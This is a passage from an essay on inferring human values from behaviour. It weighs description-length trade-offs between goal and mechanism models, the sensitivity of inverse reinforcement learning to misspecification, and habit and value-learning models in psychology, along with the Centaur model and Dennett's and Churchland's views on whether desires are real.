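| Mechanism model is 91% accurate | 14,800 |
| Goal model is 95% accurate | 2,330 |
| Goal model is 99% accurate | Never |

The length of a mechanism model only delays the switch. One person making 30 recorded choices a day would need about 235 years to make 2.6 million. But much of a mechanism is common to everybody, and the learner has to state the common part only once. With records from 1,000 people, it could reach 2.6 million choices in three months. In the long run, the switch depends only on whether the mechanism model stays more accurate. If the goal model can match its accuracy, the goal model remains the shorter of the two and the switch never happens.

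### Charging for computing time and keeping both models

The calculation so far ignores computing time. Suppose the designer adds a penalty of 0.2 bits per prediction to the mechanism model because it runs more slowly. It then overtakes the other model after about 2,550 choices instead of 1,240. If the penalty is more than 0.388 bits per prediction, the mechanism model never overtakes, because the penalty exceeds the bits it saves by predicting better. But if the designer applies a single penalty equal to the logarithm of the running time, a model that runs a million times more slowly gets only about 20 extra bits, which delays the crossover by about 50 choices. The designer has to choose the form and size of the penalty, since the data do not determine either.

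A learner could also keep both models. If it averages their predictions, weighted by each model's probability, the goal model soon has almost no influence. The goal model keeps more influence if the learner uses it for quick guesses and runs the mechanism model only when a guess isn't accurate enough.

The goal model could also remain as part of the mechanism model, since many details of what the woman does may follow from what she is trying to achieve. Suppose that, once the learner has the 20-bit goal model, it needs only 450 more bits to state the mechanism. The total is 470 bits, less than the 500 needed for the mechanism alone, so the best predictive model includes her goals. If the learner instead needs 490 more bits, the total is 510, and leaving the goals out gives a shorter model. A term for what she wants therefore remains after training for prediction if it saves more bits than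 it takes to state.

Finally, the designer could tell the learner to keep the goal model for planning on her behalf, however badly it predicts. This would prevent her goals from disappearing, but the goal model could still be as wrong about her as the optimal-agent model was about Alice.

### Too coarse and too fine

A learner whose model of a person is too coarse infers the wrong values, because it has to explain habits, mistakes and ignorance as things the person wants. If Alice procrastinates on her paper, for example, the learner infers that she doesn't care about it. As a learner trained only for accuracy collects more data, it moves from coarse models towards finer ones. Once its model is so fine that it can explain everything Alice does without values, the learner no longer infers any.

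The coarse model's error is easier to notice than the very fine model's, because a coarse model usually makes some bad predictions, such as failing to predict that Alice will write her paper on the last day. A very fine model may make almost no bad predictions, so a designer who checks only accuracy could see a learner's performance steadily improve while the learner loses the information that an assistant needs.

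### How far small errors distort the inferred values

No practical model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a small error in the behavioural model leads to only a small error in the inferred values. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a learner with a wrong model can still rank every policy correctly, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each state. A learner that assumes perfect optimality can't do this if that assumption is at all wrong, but one that assumes the softmax rule can do it even with the wrong $\beta$. This fits the strawberry example, where a wrong $\beta$ changed the inferred size of the woman's preference but not its direction.

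If the learner only has to find the best policy, the softmax rule doesn't have to describe the person exactly, as long as she is always more likely to take the best action than any other. A procrastinator doesn't meet this condition, because on most days working is best but she is more likely to wait. Neither assumption is robust to a wrong discount rate (how much less a reward counts for each step of delay) or a wrong model of how actions change the world.

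Ranking every policy correctly is a demanding standard, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how wrong the ranking can be. Its distance between two reward functions is 0 when they rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. If the learner has the discount rate even slightly wrong, it can't guarantee that the reward function it infers will be less than 0.5 from the true one in any environment where actions make a difference.

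For example, suppose the woman going out for coffee gains 90 points for pushing the café door and loses 100 points one step later, inside. If she discounts by 0.90 per step, the loss counts as 90 points at the door and cancels the gain, so she behaves the same as a woman who cares only about the coffee. But a learner that assumes she discounts by 0.91 counts the loss as 91 points, which leaves a difference of 1. If the points were a thousand times larger, the difference would be 1,000, which could easily outweigh the coffee. Because the two women behave identically, the learner must infer the same reward function for both, and at the discount rate it assumes, that function cannot be close to the truth for both.

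A wrong model of the environment causes a similar problem. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery floor on which someone who steps right is equally likely to move right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One reward function gives 1 point for each of these moves. Another gives −1, 3 and 1 respectively, which also average 1. A learner cannot tell them apart from behaviour on the slippery floor, but on a dry floor the first rewards a step to the right and the second penalises it.

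These worst-case results rule out a general guarantee but do not show that errors are usually large, and few people would assign thousands of points to a café door. Skalse and Abate accept that some of the results might not hold if the learner considered only plausible reward functions. For instance, if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, a wrong discount rate need not change the best policy. The designer would still have to make sure that the true reward function was among the plausible ones.

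Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They also found that a tiny error in the human model could cause a huge error in the inferred reward, but to produce this they had to place the error on exactly the actions in the learner's data. They then proved that if behaviour is strongly log-concave, the expected squared error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Roughly, this condition means that making an option more rewarding never leads a person to switch away from it, so someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves.

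The researchers tested this in simulated navigation tasks and in a game where the player lands a spacecraft. Ten people played the game, and many crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players and treated its behaviour as the true human behaviour. The learner had to infer where the players were trying to land. Its estimate steadily improved as its model of the player changed from a nearly perfect pilot to one closer to the human players.

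The landing site was a single number, which is much simpler than a person's values. Skalse and Abate also object that the bound compares the numerical values of two reward functions, which can be very close even when the functions rank policies in opposite orders. It is unclear how often human behavior meets the log-concavity condition. In a later talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Anca Dragan said that the condition "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost". She still concluded that better models of people would probably lead to better reward models.

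That conclusion applies only to models that contain a reward function. Hong and colleagues' theorem compares accounts of how a person acts on her values, so it supports adding psychological detail to those accounts. It does not apply to a model that predicts her behavior from her neurons, because that model has no reward function that could be right or wrong.

### Adding the right detail may not be enough

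Even a correct behavioural model can leave the values unclear. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies people who discount hyperbolically, as Alice might. In one example, a person considers buying a gym membership. Buying it has a reward of $-1$, exercising at the next step has a reward of $-16$, and the benefit one step later is worth 30. With weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, the plan is worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$, so joining seems worthwhile. Once she has joined, exercising counts as the full $-16$ and the benefit is worth only 15, so she would rather go home.

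Faced with this conflict, she might stick to her original plan and exercise, join without foreseeing that she will go home, or foresee this and not join. Skalse and Abate built a behavioural model for each of these cases. They proved that even unlimited data from such a person generally leave her reward function too ambiguous to determine the best policy for someone who discounts consistently. Steinhardt and Evans avoided most of this ambiguity in their simulation by fixing everything about Alice's rewards except the value of finishing the paper.

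Recent work examines other errors in the standard models. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers people who fail to notice things. In one test, the researchers applied ordinary IRL, which assumes unlimited attention, to simulated behaviour in an environment with cones, parked cars and patches of ice, and let it add a bonus for crossing the ice. Such a learner could fit the behaviour of someone who overlooked the ice by inferring that they liked it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that a person's way of choosing stays fixed, so a learner can study someone who is still working out what to do.

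*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how behaviour relates to rewards from examples in which the rewards are already known, instead of assuming a behavioural model. This could capture biases that no researcher has thought of. For ambitious value learning, though, someone would first have to supply correct labels for what people value, and the learner would pick up any mistakes in them.

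### Training on counterfactual situations

Steinhardt proposes judging a latent variable by how well it predicts across many situations, including ones that have not happened. The learner would then have to get right any part of a person's utility function that would change what she does in one of those situations. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks, for example, would wrongly predict that she would turn down a shortcut. He admits that it is less clear how to train a learner this way, since nobody observes what people do in situations that never arise.

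But researchers can create some of these situations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let a learner choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. In the café, for example, one could add a corridor so that getting from the door to the inside takes two steps. The loss of 100 points would then be worth only 81 at the door, so it would no longer cancel the gain of 90, and a woman who values pushing the door would behave differently from one who values only coffee. Rawat and Rust cite a related proof that sufficiently varied environments let a learner predict behaviour in new ones even if it cannot fully recover the reward function.

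Villin and colleagues needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well, because they chose the most informative environments. This is strong evidence that varied situations help when the behavioural model is right. Their main results assume that the expert is optimal apart from a known amount of noise. Otherwise, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal, so it is much weaker for a procrastinator than for a skilled driver.

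Varied situations can also speed up the loss of values. Suppose half of the 1,240 choices in the description-length example had come from unusual situations, in which the goal model was right only 60 per cent of the time and the mechanism model was still right 99 per cent of the time. The goal model would then need 0.72 bits per choice on average, and the mechanism model would overtake it after about 750 choices. Similarly, in the fruit-eater example, crisps and heroin, rather than another year of fruit, exposed the faults in the simpler accounts of what she wanted.

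Some unusual situations favour a model that includes a person's goals over a shallow mechanical one, but they give a learner no reason to prefer it to a mechanical model that predicts correctly everywhere. Suppose a woman takes the train to see her sister every Sunday. When the trains aren't running, a model of her habits predicts that she will still walk to the station, while a model that includes her wish to see her sister predicts that she will look for a bus. A complete model of her brain would also predict that she looks for a bus.

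The outcome therefore depends on which situations the designer includes. Steinhardt says that they should be "reasonable", and a designer might leave out heroin injections and head injuries on the grounds that they interfere with a person's values instead of revealing them. That may be sensible, but it relies on a view about what the person's values are, which the learner was supposed to find out. Even with a careful selection, the theory that Bob the smoker values smoking could still pass the test.

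Steinhardt and Evans discuss a narrower selection of choices, based on the idea that people choose closer to their values when they put more effort into deciding. A person might think for a long time, consult experts or try each option first. If choices made after enough reflection reliably indicate what someone values, a learner that predicts those choices has learned the values. It could still use a model of neurons to predict them, because the values would lie in the choices rather than in any term of the model. Steinhardt and Evans say that turning this idea into a practical and safe algorithm remains difficult.

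## What more detailed models of human choice have found

If adding detail to a model eventually replaces what a person wants with the mechanisms behind their choices, the most accurate models of choice should have no term for value. Psychologists and neuroscientists have fitted many models to the choices of people and animals, and some have also looked for value in the brain. They usually use "value" to mean how much reward an option or action will bring, which is narrower than what a person cares about. A model can therefore drop this term and still include something the person is trying to achieve.

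### Value in the brain

Economists often describe people as if they gave every option a number and chose the option with the highest, though most don't claim that anyone really does this. The economist Milton Friedman compared people making choices to a trained billiards player, who makes excellent shots as if he understood geometry. Many neuroscientists have taken the idea more literally and looked for these numbers in the brain, particularly in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. They found neurons whose firing rises or falls as an option becomes more attractive.

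Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (2021), doubt that neurons in this brain region encode value. By value they mean a score on a single scale that covers everything from food to free time, so an apple has a score even without an orange to compare it with. In an early experiment on monkeys, neurons responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better, and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. These responses look more like a preference between the options than a fixed score. Attention and planned movements also tend to vary with value, so a neuron that seems to encode value could be responding to either of those instead.

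Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test. If the neurons use a single scale, two pictures that each promise 0.1 ml of juice should together produce about the same response as one picture that promises 0.2 ml. As far as they knew, nobody had tried this.

Some research suggests that brains often learn what to do without storing how good each action is. Suppose four actions bring 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. A program that learns this way might finish with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so it always takes the third action. Anyone who read those weights as values would conclude that the fourth action was worthless, although it brings as much juice as the third.

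People can behave in a similar way. Hayden and Niv cite an experiment in which people learned to choose between two options that sometimes brought a reward, and separately between two that sometimes brought a punishment. The researchers then offered them a choice between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one. People tended to take the punishing one, apparently because they had learned to pick it in its original pair. A learner that saw only this choice and assumed softmax would infer that they preferred punishment to reward.

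In this account, reward still determines which actions the program learns to repeat, even though the program has no score for each action when it chooses. A learner inferring values is looking for something closer to what a person finds rewarding than to those scores. Hayden and Niv also accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to. Their article is an opinion piece that reinterprets earlier experiments, so it does not show that a model without values predicts choices better. Its argument is also about neurons, and it does not rule out that people have preferences. As Hayden and Niv say, a woman may prefer oranges to apples without consulting any internal number.

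### Habits that copy earlier choices

The case for dropping value is stronger for habits. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes the standard account, in which a habit depends on a stored estimate of how much reward an action has brought in the long run. In *Habits without values* (2019), Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig replaced this estimate with a rule that each time an animal takes an action in a situation, it becomes more likely to take that action there again, whatever the result.

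The habit system works alongside a goal-directed system that does use values. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, simulated an animal that chooses between two actions. At first, action A brings a reward half the time and action B never does. After 1,000 trials, the reward rates swap. The goal-directed system soon learns that B is now better, but the habit system keeps favouring A until the animal has chosen B consistently for some time. Each choice depends on a weighted combination of the two systems.

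Suppose the woman who likes strawberries takes one every day at four o'clock. A learner using the standard account of habits would treat this as evidence of how rewarding strawberries have been. On Miller and colleagues' account, her taking one today is mainly evidence that she took one on previous days. The habit still contains some information about her values, because it began with choices she made for a reason. A learner could use it as evidence of what she wanted when the habit formed, but that evidence may be years out of date.

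Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig tested their model in computer simulations, not on living creatures (The Brown Daily Herald, *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward*, 2019). The simulations reproduced known features of habits, such as continuing to work for a reward after it has lost its appeal. Later, *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026) fitted a model to the behaviour of people carrying out sequences of actions and found evidence that they learned habits through repetition alone. The habitual sequence improved a person's performance when it matched what they were trying to do.

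Some behaviour that appears value-free does respond to a large enough change in value. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, reviewed experiments in which a cue prompts an action associated with a particular reward. Letting participants eat their fill of the reward did not weaken the action, but making the reward thoroughly unattractive did. A habit system alone would not predict this. Miller and colleagues could explain it if the goal-directed system takes over when the outcome becomes bad enough, but then a model that predicts people well in both cases must include that system, and therefore values.

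### Learning from rewards

Models of habits were always likely to do without values. Learning from rewards is a harder test, because models of it have relied on estimated value for decades. *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account* (Collins, 2025) reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants, including children, older adults and people with schizophrenia. In most of the experiments, participants had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture, such as a cat or an elephant. Each block had two to six pictures.

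A standard value-learning model keeps a strength $w$ for each pairing of picture and key, and updates it after every press:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(r - w).$$

The outcome $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the participant learns. In Collins's habit process, $r$ is 1 whatever the outcome. Suppose $w$ starts at 0.33, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and someone presses the same wrong key for the elephant twice. In the value-learning model the strength of that pairing falls to 0.27, but in the habit process it rises to 0.46. (Collins's fitted model also allows a smaller step after an error.)

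Mistakes therefore distinguish the two models. Each picture has two wrong keys, so whenever a participant pressed one, Collins counted how often they had already pressed each of the two for that picture. A person who learns from errors should mostly avoid the wrong key they have tried more often. Participants did this when there were few pictures to remember. With six pictures, the tendency disappeared in four of the five datasets that tested that many. Late in learning, participants in two of the datasets were more likely to repeat an old error than to make the other one.

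A combination of working memory and habit could reproduce this pattern, but no combination of working memory and value learning that Collins tried could. The version with habit also fitted best in every dataset on a measure that rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters. In an experiment with 34 participants where the feedback was sometimes misleading, the best model again included a habit process unaffected by outcomes.

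Collins's result is the clearest example here of a better model dropping a value term. Outcomes still affect choices through working memory, which participants use to avoid repeating recent mistakes. Neither working memory nor the habit process could learn the task well alone. In a simulated choice between two options, the habit process alone performed at chance. When working memory contributed half of the decision, the simulated person chose the good option more often, the habit process copied those choices, and the result looked like value learning. A researcher who fitted a value-learning model to this behaviour could therefore estimate a value that no part of the simulated person had stored.

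The conclusion may not extend to all learning from rewards. Adding value learning to the model with working memory and habit made the fit worse, but the combined model could also reproduce the errors, so Collins does not rule it out. In other experiments, people are tested much later, when working memory cannot help, and their choices do fit the standard account. *Working memory as a representational template for reinforcement learning* proposes that working memory supplies the categories and value learning then operates on them.

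These experiments also leave out most of what makes value inference difficult. The experimenters told participants to find the correct key, so everybody knew the goal in advance. A value term dropped out of the model of how people find the key, but a similar term might not drop out of a model of how someone decides whether to have children. People making that decision might compare outcomes more deliberately, or not at all, and we can't tell which from key presses.

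### Inferring goals and beliefs together

Some neuroscientists have added detail to their models of animals while keeping a reward function. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, assume that an animal acts almost optimally given its beliefs about how the world works, but that those beliefs may be wrong. The learner is given the cues the animal received and the actions it took, and looks for the combination of beliefs, rewards and costs that makes those actions most likely.

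Wu and colleagues tested the method on a simulated animal foraging at two boxes, where food appeared and disappeared out of sight. Coloured lights gave an unreliable hint about whether a box contained food. At each step, food returned to an empty first box with a probability of 0.15, but the animal believed the probability was 0.2. Pressing the button to open a box cost it 0.3 of a food reward, and travelling between boxes cost 0.4. A learner that assumed the animal knew the true probability might have attributed some of its button presses to a lower cost of pressing. The method inferred the animal's mistaken beliefs and its costs together, and recovered both.

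This change improves an inferred value just as modeling forgetting did for the person who kept resetting passwords. But the simulated animal was built to match the method's assumptions, so the method's success on it does not show that real animals have reward functions. *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) reported the method's first application to experimental data, from monkeys that used a joystick to reach a target that appeared briefly on a screen. The model estimated where a monkey believed it was, how certain it was, and how it weighed rewards against the effort of acting.

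The inferred beliefs can also help researchers interpret neural activity. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) infers beliefs from behaviour, then looks for patterns of activity that represent them. It demonstrates this method on an artificial neural network that had learned a foraging task. *Population coding of strategic variables during foraging in freely moving macaques* uses recordings from macaques' brains. It interprets some patterns of activity as a monkey's current beliefs about reward and uses them to predict whether the monkey will switch boxes.

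A value term remains in all of this work because the researchers put one in. Xaq Pitkow, who helped develop inverse rational control, told Cashin-Garbutt in *Extracting rational thoughts from behaviour* (2021) that by "rational" he means "optimal but for the wrong model", and that all apparent irrationality might turn out to be rational under the right assumptions. A method that allows enough freedom in those assumptions can assign goals to almost anything, which is the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* gives a reward-based account of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only about 300 neurons. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that an animal wants things in the sense that people do.

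A better test is whether the inferred reward still gives good predictions when conditions change. *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network* (2021) tries this with simulated neurons. It uses the activity of a network's neurons to infer the reward function the network is optimising, then uses that function to predict how the network will respond when activity is penalised more heavily. So the same system can be described in terms of neurons or reward, and the reward description can be useful for prediction. But this network was optimising a reward, and nobody knows whether human brains do this.

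### Centaur

The researchers who built the models above chose each model's parts by hand. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) instead trained a language model to predict people's choices. They converted 160 psychological experiments, with about 60,000 participants and 10.7 million choices, into text and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on it. For each choice, the resulting model, Centaur, takes in a description of the experiment and everything the participant has done so far, and assigns a probability to each possible response.

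Binz and colleagues compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 existing models, many of which contain a term for value. The table shows the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model assigned to participants' actual responses.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Existing cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
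| Choice among three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new kind of task | 19% | 15% | None available |

Centaur consistently outperforms models with values, but only by a moderate margin except in the third test, where the existing model transferred badly from the two-option task. Part of the lead may come from Centaur's use of a participant's earlier choices, which could let it adapt its predictions to that person, while each existing model used one set of parameters for everybody.

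Centaur is also very large. It adds parameters equal to 0.15 per cent of Llama's 70 billion, or about 105 million, which take 1.7 billion bits to state at 16 bits each. Centaur saves about 0.19 bits per choice compared with the existing models, so it would need about 9 billion choices to offset that length, over 800 times as many as the dataset contains. This calculation is crude, since the parameters could probably be compressed and it leaves out the length of Llama itself. Still, on the present data, a learner that minimized total description length would choose the shorter models, while one that selected only for accuracy would choose Centaur.

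Centaur has no part that its designers labelled as value, but it may still represent participants' goals somewhere among its parameters, since Llama learned from text in which people constantly explain behaviour by what they want. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing one of the tasks better than Llama's did. This shows some similarity between Centaur and the brain, but not whether either contains a value. Binz and colleagues suggest examining Centaur's internal representations in future work.

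Several critics doubt that Centaur models the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition because it proposes no mental mechanism. A real theory of memory rules out some results, such as people remembering an event better as time passes. Orr and colleagues argue that the same training could make Centaur reproduce even those results. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) questions whether Centaur understands task instructions. This matters for value inference because the instructions usually state the participants' goal. If Centaur can predict choices without using that information, it may be relying on response habits that would not carry over to a new goal.

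Centaur can also behave in ways that no person could. Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* reports that the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found it could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually manage about seven, and could give reaction times of one millisecond. An assistant that used Centaur to predict how someone would respond to an unfamiliar situation could not safely assume that Centaur would be as accurate as it was in familiar experiments.

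Even a perfect version of Centaur would not solve the problem of separating goals from mistakes. In a two-stage game that Binz and colleagues used, some people plan ahead, some repeat whatever was rewarded last time, and many do both. Centaur's simulated players showed a similar mixture. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) counts any move away from planning as suboptimal, but this judgement comes from an analysis of the game, not from Centaur, which had only learned to reproduce what people do. A designer who wants to know what a player values still needs a behavioural model, whether the choices come from the player or from a simulation.

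### A short model that matches Centaur

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a much simpler model. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each one positively. Some experts were more reliable than others. The original study considered three strategies, including one in which people add up all the ratings and give more weight to the more reliable experts.

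The researchers prompted another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. Its suggested explanation was that participants counted positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formula, which predicted the choices better than any of the original strategies but worse than Centaur. They then examined the choices that only Centaur had predicted well. When the best expert liked one product and the two weakest experts liked the other, the formula always favoured the second product, but participants sometimes chose the first.

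Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting the ratings and following the best expert. This improved the score from 181.7 to 71.7, where lower is better. The new model can be written in a few lines, and it scored slightly better than Centaur, a language model with 70 billion parameters, which scored 72.5.

This result counts against the idea that the best predictor must be a mechanism without values. Both parts of the final formula keep a value term, a score for each product, and use softmax to turn the scores into choices. But the score no longer means what it did in the original weighted strategy. It now reflects a mixture of shortcuts for using expert advice, and it may be a poor guide to which product the person would enjoy owning. The experiment had fewer than 100 participants and involved one kind of choice, so it is an encouraging example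 rather than evidence that a short formula always exists.

### What language models assume about people

A designer could also rely on a general language model, which is trained on a great deal of text about people and can infer what they want without an explicit formula for their behaviour. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' simulations and predictions of people's choices with a large dataset of human decisions. The models' answers were closer to expected value theory, in which people choose the option with the highest average payoff.

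Suppose someone can choose between £45 for certain and a 50 per cent chance of £100. The gamble is worth £50 on average, so expected value theory predicts that they will take it, but many people would prefer the certain £45. A learner that assumes the theory would have to treat that choice as a mistake or infer another reason for it.

People also tend to assume that others are rational. When Liu and colleagues gave the language models another set of decisions and asked what could be inferred from them, the models' inferences correlated highly with people's. The models had apparently learned how people interpret each other, which differs from how people choose. A designer who checked a model's inferences by asking volunteers whether they seemed reasonable might miss the error, because the volunteers would make the same one.

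Liu and colleagues tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, which much stronger models have since replaced. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that, across several generations of language models, larger and more advanced ones gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but often gave rational answers to questions about beliefs. Their study tested the models' own choices, which may differ from the choices the models predict people will make. Training a model on real decisions, as Binz and colleagues did, can correct its predictions, but it can't correct its inferences about values in the same way.

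## Whether a finer description makes values unreal

Even if a learner's model predicts everything a woman does from the particles in and around her, and has no term for what she wants, she may still want things. Ambitious value learning has a target only if those wants are real, and the designer's task is then to get a learner to represent them.

### What the Martians would miss

Dennett accepts that Nozick's Martians could predict Wall Street from particles alone, but he thinks they would miss something objective. He imagines them watching a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predicting exactly how his fingers will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate as he speaks. But the broker could have used other fingers or other words, or a different broker could have placed the order, and the market would have responded the same way. The Martians could discover this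 by simulating each variation, but without the idea of an order for shares, they would have only an endless list of movements that happen to have the same effect.

Dennett then sets up a prediction contest. A Martian and a human hear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, repeating that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss and asking for a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating the whole journey, including the moment when the driver slows down to avoid a collision five miles away. The human knew nothing about that near miss, so the correct prediction looks like magic to the Martian.

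A member of Dennett's audience in Oxford pointed out that a Martian who included the human in its calculations would also have predicted the human's prediction. Dennett agreed, but replied that the Martian still could not explain how someone with so little information got the answer right. The story is a good reason to think wants are real, but it gives no reason for a learner that aims only at accuracy to represent them.

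### A test for real patterns

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, proposes a test for whether a pattern is real. He uses an image of 900 dots in ten rows. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, starting with black, which produces five black bars. A computer program then changes some of the dots at random. The image can be transmitted by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by describing the bars and listing the exceptions. Dennett counts a pattern as real if it allows a description of the data shorter than the full list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

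If describing the bars takes 50 bits, and an efficient code records the exceptions, the totals are roughly as follows.

| Dots that break the pattern | Bits for the bars and the exceptions |
|---|---|
| 1% | 123 |
| 10% | 472 |
| 25% | 780 |
| 33% | 873 |
| 50% | 950 |

The bars pass the test even when a third of the dots break the pattern, but not when half do, because the image is then random.

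Dennett's test also applies to the earlier comparison between a model of a woman's goals and a model of the mechanism behind her choices. After 5,000 choices between two options, a full list of them takes 5,000 bits, the goal model takes 2,365 and the mechanism model takes 904. A learner that picks the shortest description will drop the goal model. Her goals still pass the test easily, because it compares a description with the full list, not with the shortest alternative. A better model of the woman therefore doesn't make her goals unreal.

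By this standard, not everything has wants. Dennett jokes that one could treat the lectern in his lecture room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but we could already predict that without giving it beliefs or wants. Still, the test is easy to pass. The rule "She usually does what she did yesterday" would also shorten the record of a woman's choices, but nobody would call it a value.

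### A chess player made of dots

Dennett's next example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a world whose physics is completely known. It is a grid of cells that are either on or off, and each cell has eight neighbours. At each step, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on. If exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next step. Otherwise it is off. This rule predicts every future state of the grid perfectly.

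In Conway's Game of Life, cells never move, but a five-cell shape called a glider reappears one square further along a diagonal every four steps. People who know this can predict where the glider will go without applying the rule to each cell. Gliders and other shapes could, in principle, be parts of a general-purpose computer. A self-reproducing version would need about 10 trillion cells.

A computer built in Conway's Game of Life could run a chess program. Someone who knew this could predict its next move by looking for a good one, instead of calculating the states of trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Conway's rule contains nothing about chess, yet a person who denied that the grid was playing chess would be missing something. The example shows that a complete low-level account can leave out a real goal, though not that people's goals are as clear as the program's,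 which a programmer gave it.

### Churchland's case for elimination

The philosopher Paul Churchland takes the opposite view, eliminative materialism, which holds that beliefs and desires may not exist. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) argues that everyday psychology is a theory with its own rough laws. One is that people who fear something want it not to happen. Another is that people who want an outcome, and believe they can bring it about by a particular action, will take that action unless they have conflicting desires or prefer another method.

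Chemists once had a theory that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. Later chemists stopped believing in phlogiston, rather than discovering what it was made of. Churchland thinks that neuroscientists might likewise stop believing in desires.

Churchland points out that everyday psychology explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, mental illness or the way infants learn before they can speak. People explain each other's behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did, and they have stopped applying everyday psychology to much of what it once covered, such as the anger of the wind and the jealousy of the moon. Physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience increasingly fit together, but everyday psychology does not fit with them. Churchland concludes only that people should take seriously the possibility of eliminating everyday psychology.

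He also sketches a possible replacement, in which neuroscientists find that the brain's states are best described as shapes in a space of four or five dimensions. A sentence such as "I want to go home" would be like a shadow of one of these shapes. It would carry some information about the speaker's brain state, but no state in the new theory would correspond to the want.

Collins's model of learning from rewards, which replaces stored values with memory and habit, is a small-scale example of how a finer description of people could eliminate their values. But the model removes only one value term from an account of how people learn, which is far less than removing everything they want.

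### Replies to Churchland

The philosopher William Lycan observes that all the arguments for eliminating beliefs and desires assume that everyday psychology is a theory. If "I want to go home" is partly a request, for example, a discovery about neurons can't refute that part of it. But a learner that infers values uses people's wants to predict their behaviour, so for value inference it is reasonable to assume, as Churchland does, that everyday psychology is a theory.

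Functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of, say that neuroscience cannot replace desires because many different physical systems could have them. Churchland answers that alchemists could have saved their theory in the same way. They believed that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. When chemists found no such spirit, the alchemists could have said that "having the spirit of mercury" meant being shiny and easy to melt. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a definition can protect a theory from evidence. The comparison is weaker on predictive success, because by Churchland's own account alchemists owed their results more to practical skills than to their theory, whereas the human who overheard Mrs Gardner needed to know what the people involved wanted.

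Some critics say eliminativism refutes itself, because anyone who asserts it must believe it. Churchland compares them to a seventeenth-century philosopher who thinks living things contain a vital spirit and argues that anyone who denies this must be dead. Both arguments assume the theory in dispute, so Churchland is right to reject the critics' objection.

Another objection is that everyday psychology sets a standard of rationality that no description of neurons could replace. Churchland expects people to keep such standards but restate them in terms of a better theory, and he thinks this may change what they value. He is writing about good thinking, not about what people want from life, but if the same were true of their other values, the result would be closer to changing those values than to losing them.

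Dennett accepts that a description of the brain could predict some of what everyday psychology treats as noise. He doubts that people would switch to it, because it might be so detailed that it is hardly shorter than a full list of the data. This reason is weaker for a learner with far more computing power than a person. But the learner's choice of model doesn't determine whether the pattern that everyday psychology describes exists. To show that it doesn't exist, Churchland would have to show that attributing desires to people doesn't help to predict them, and he agrees that it does help.

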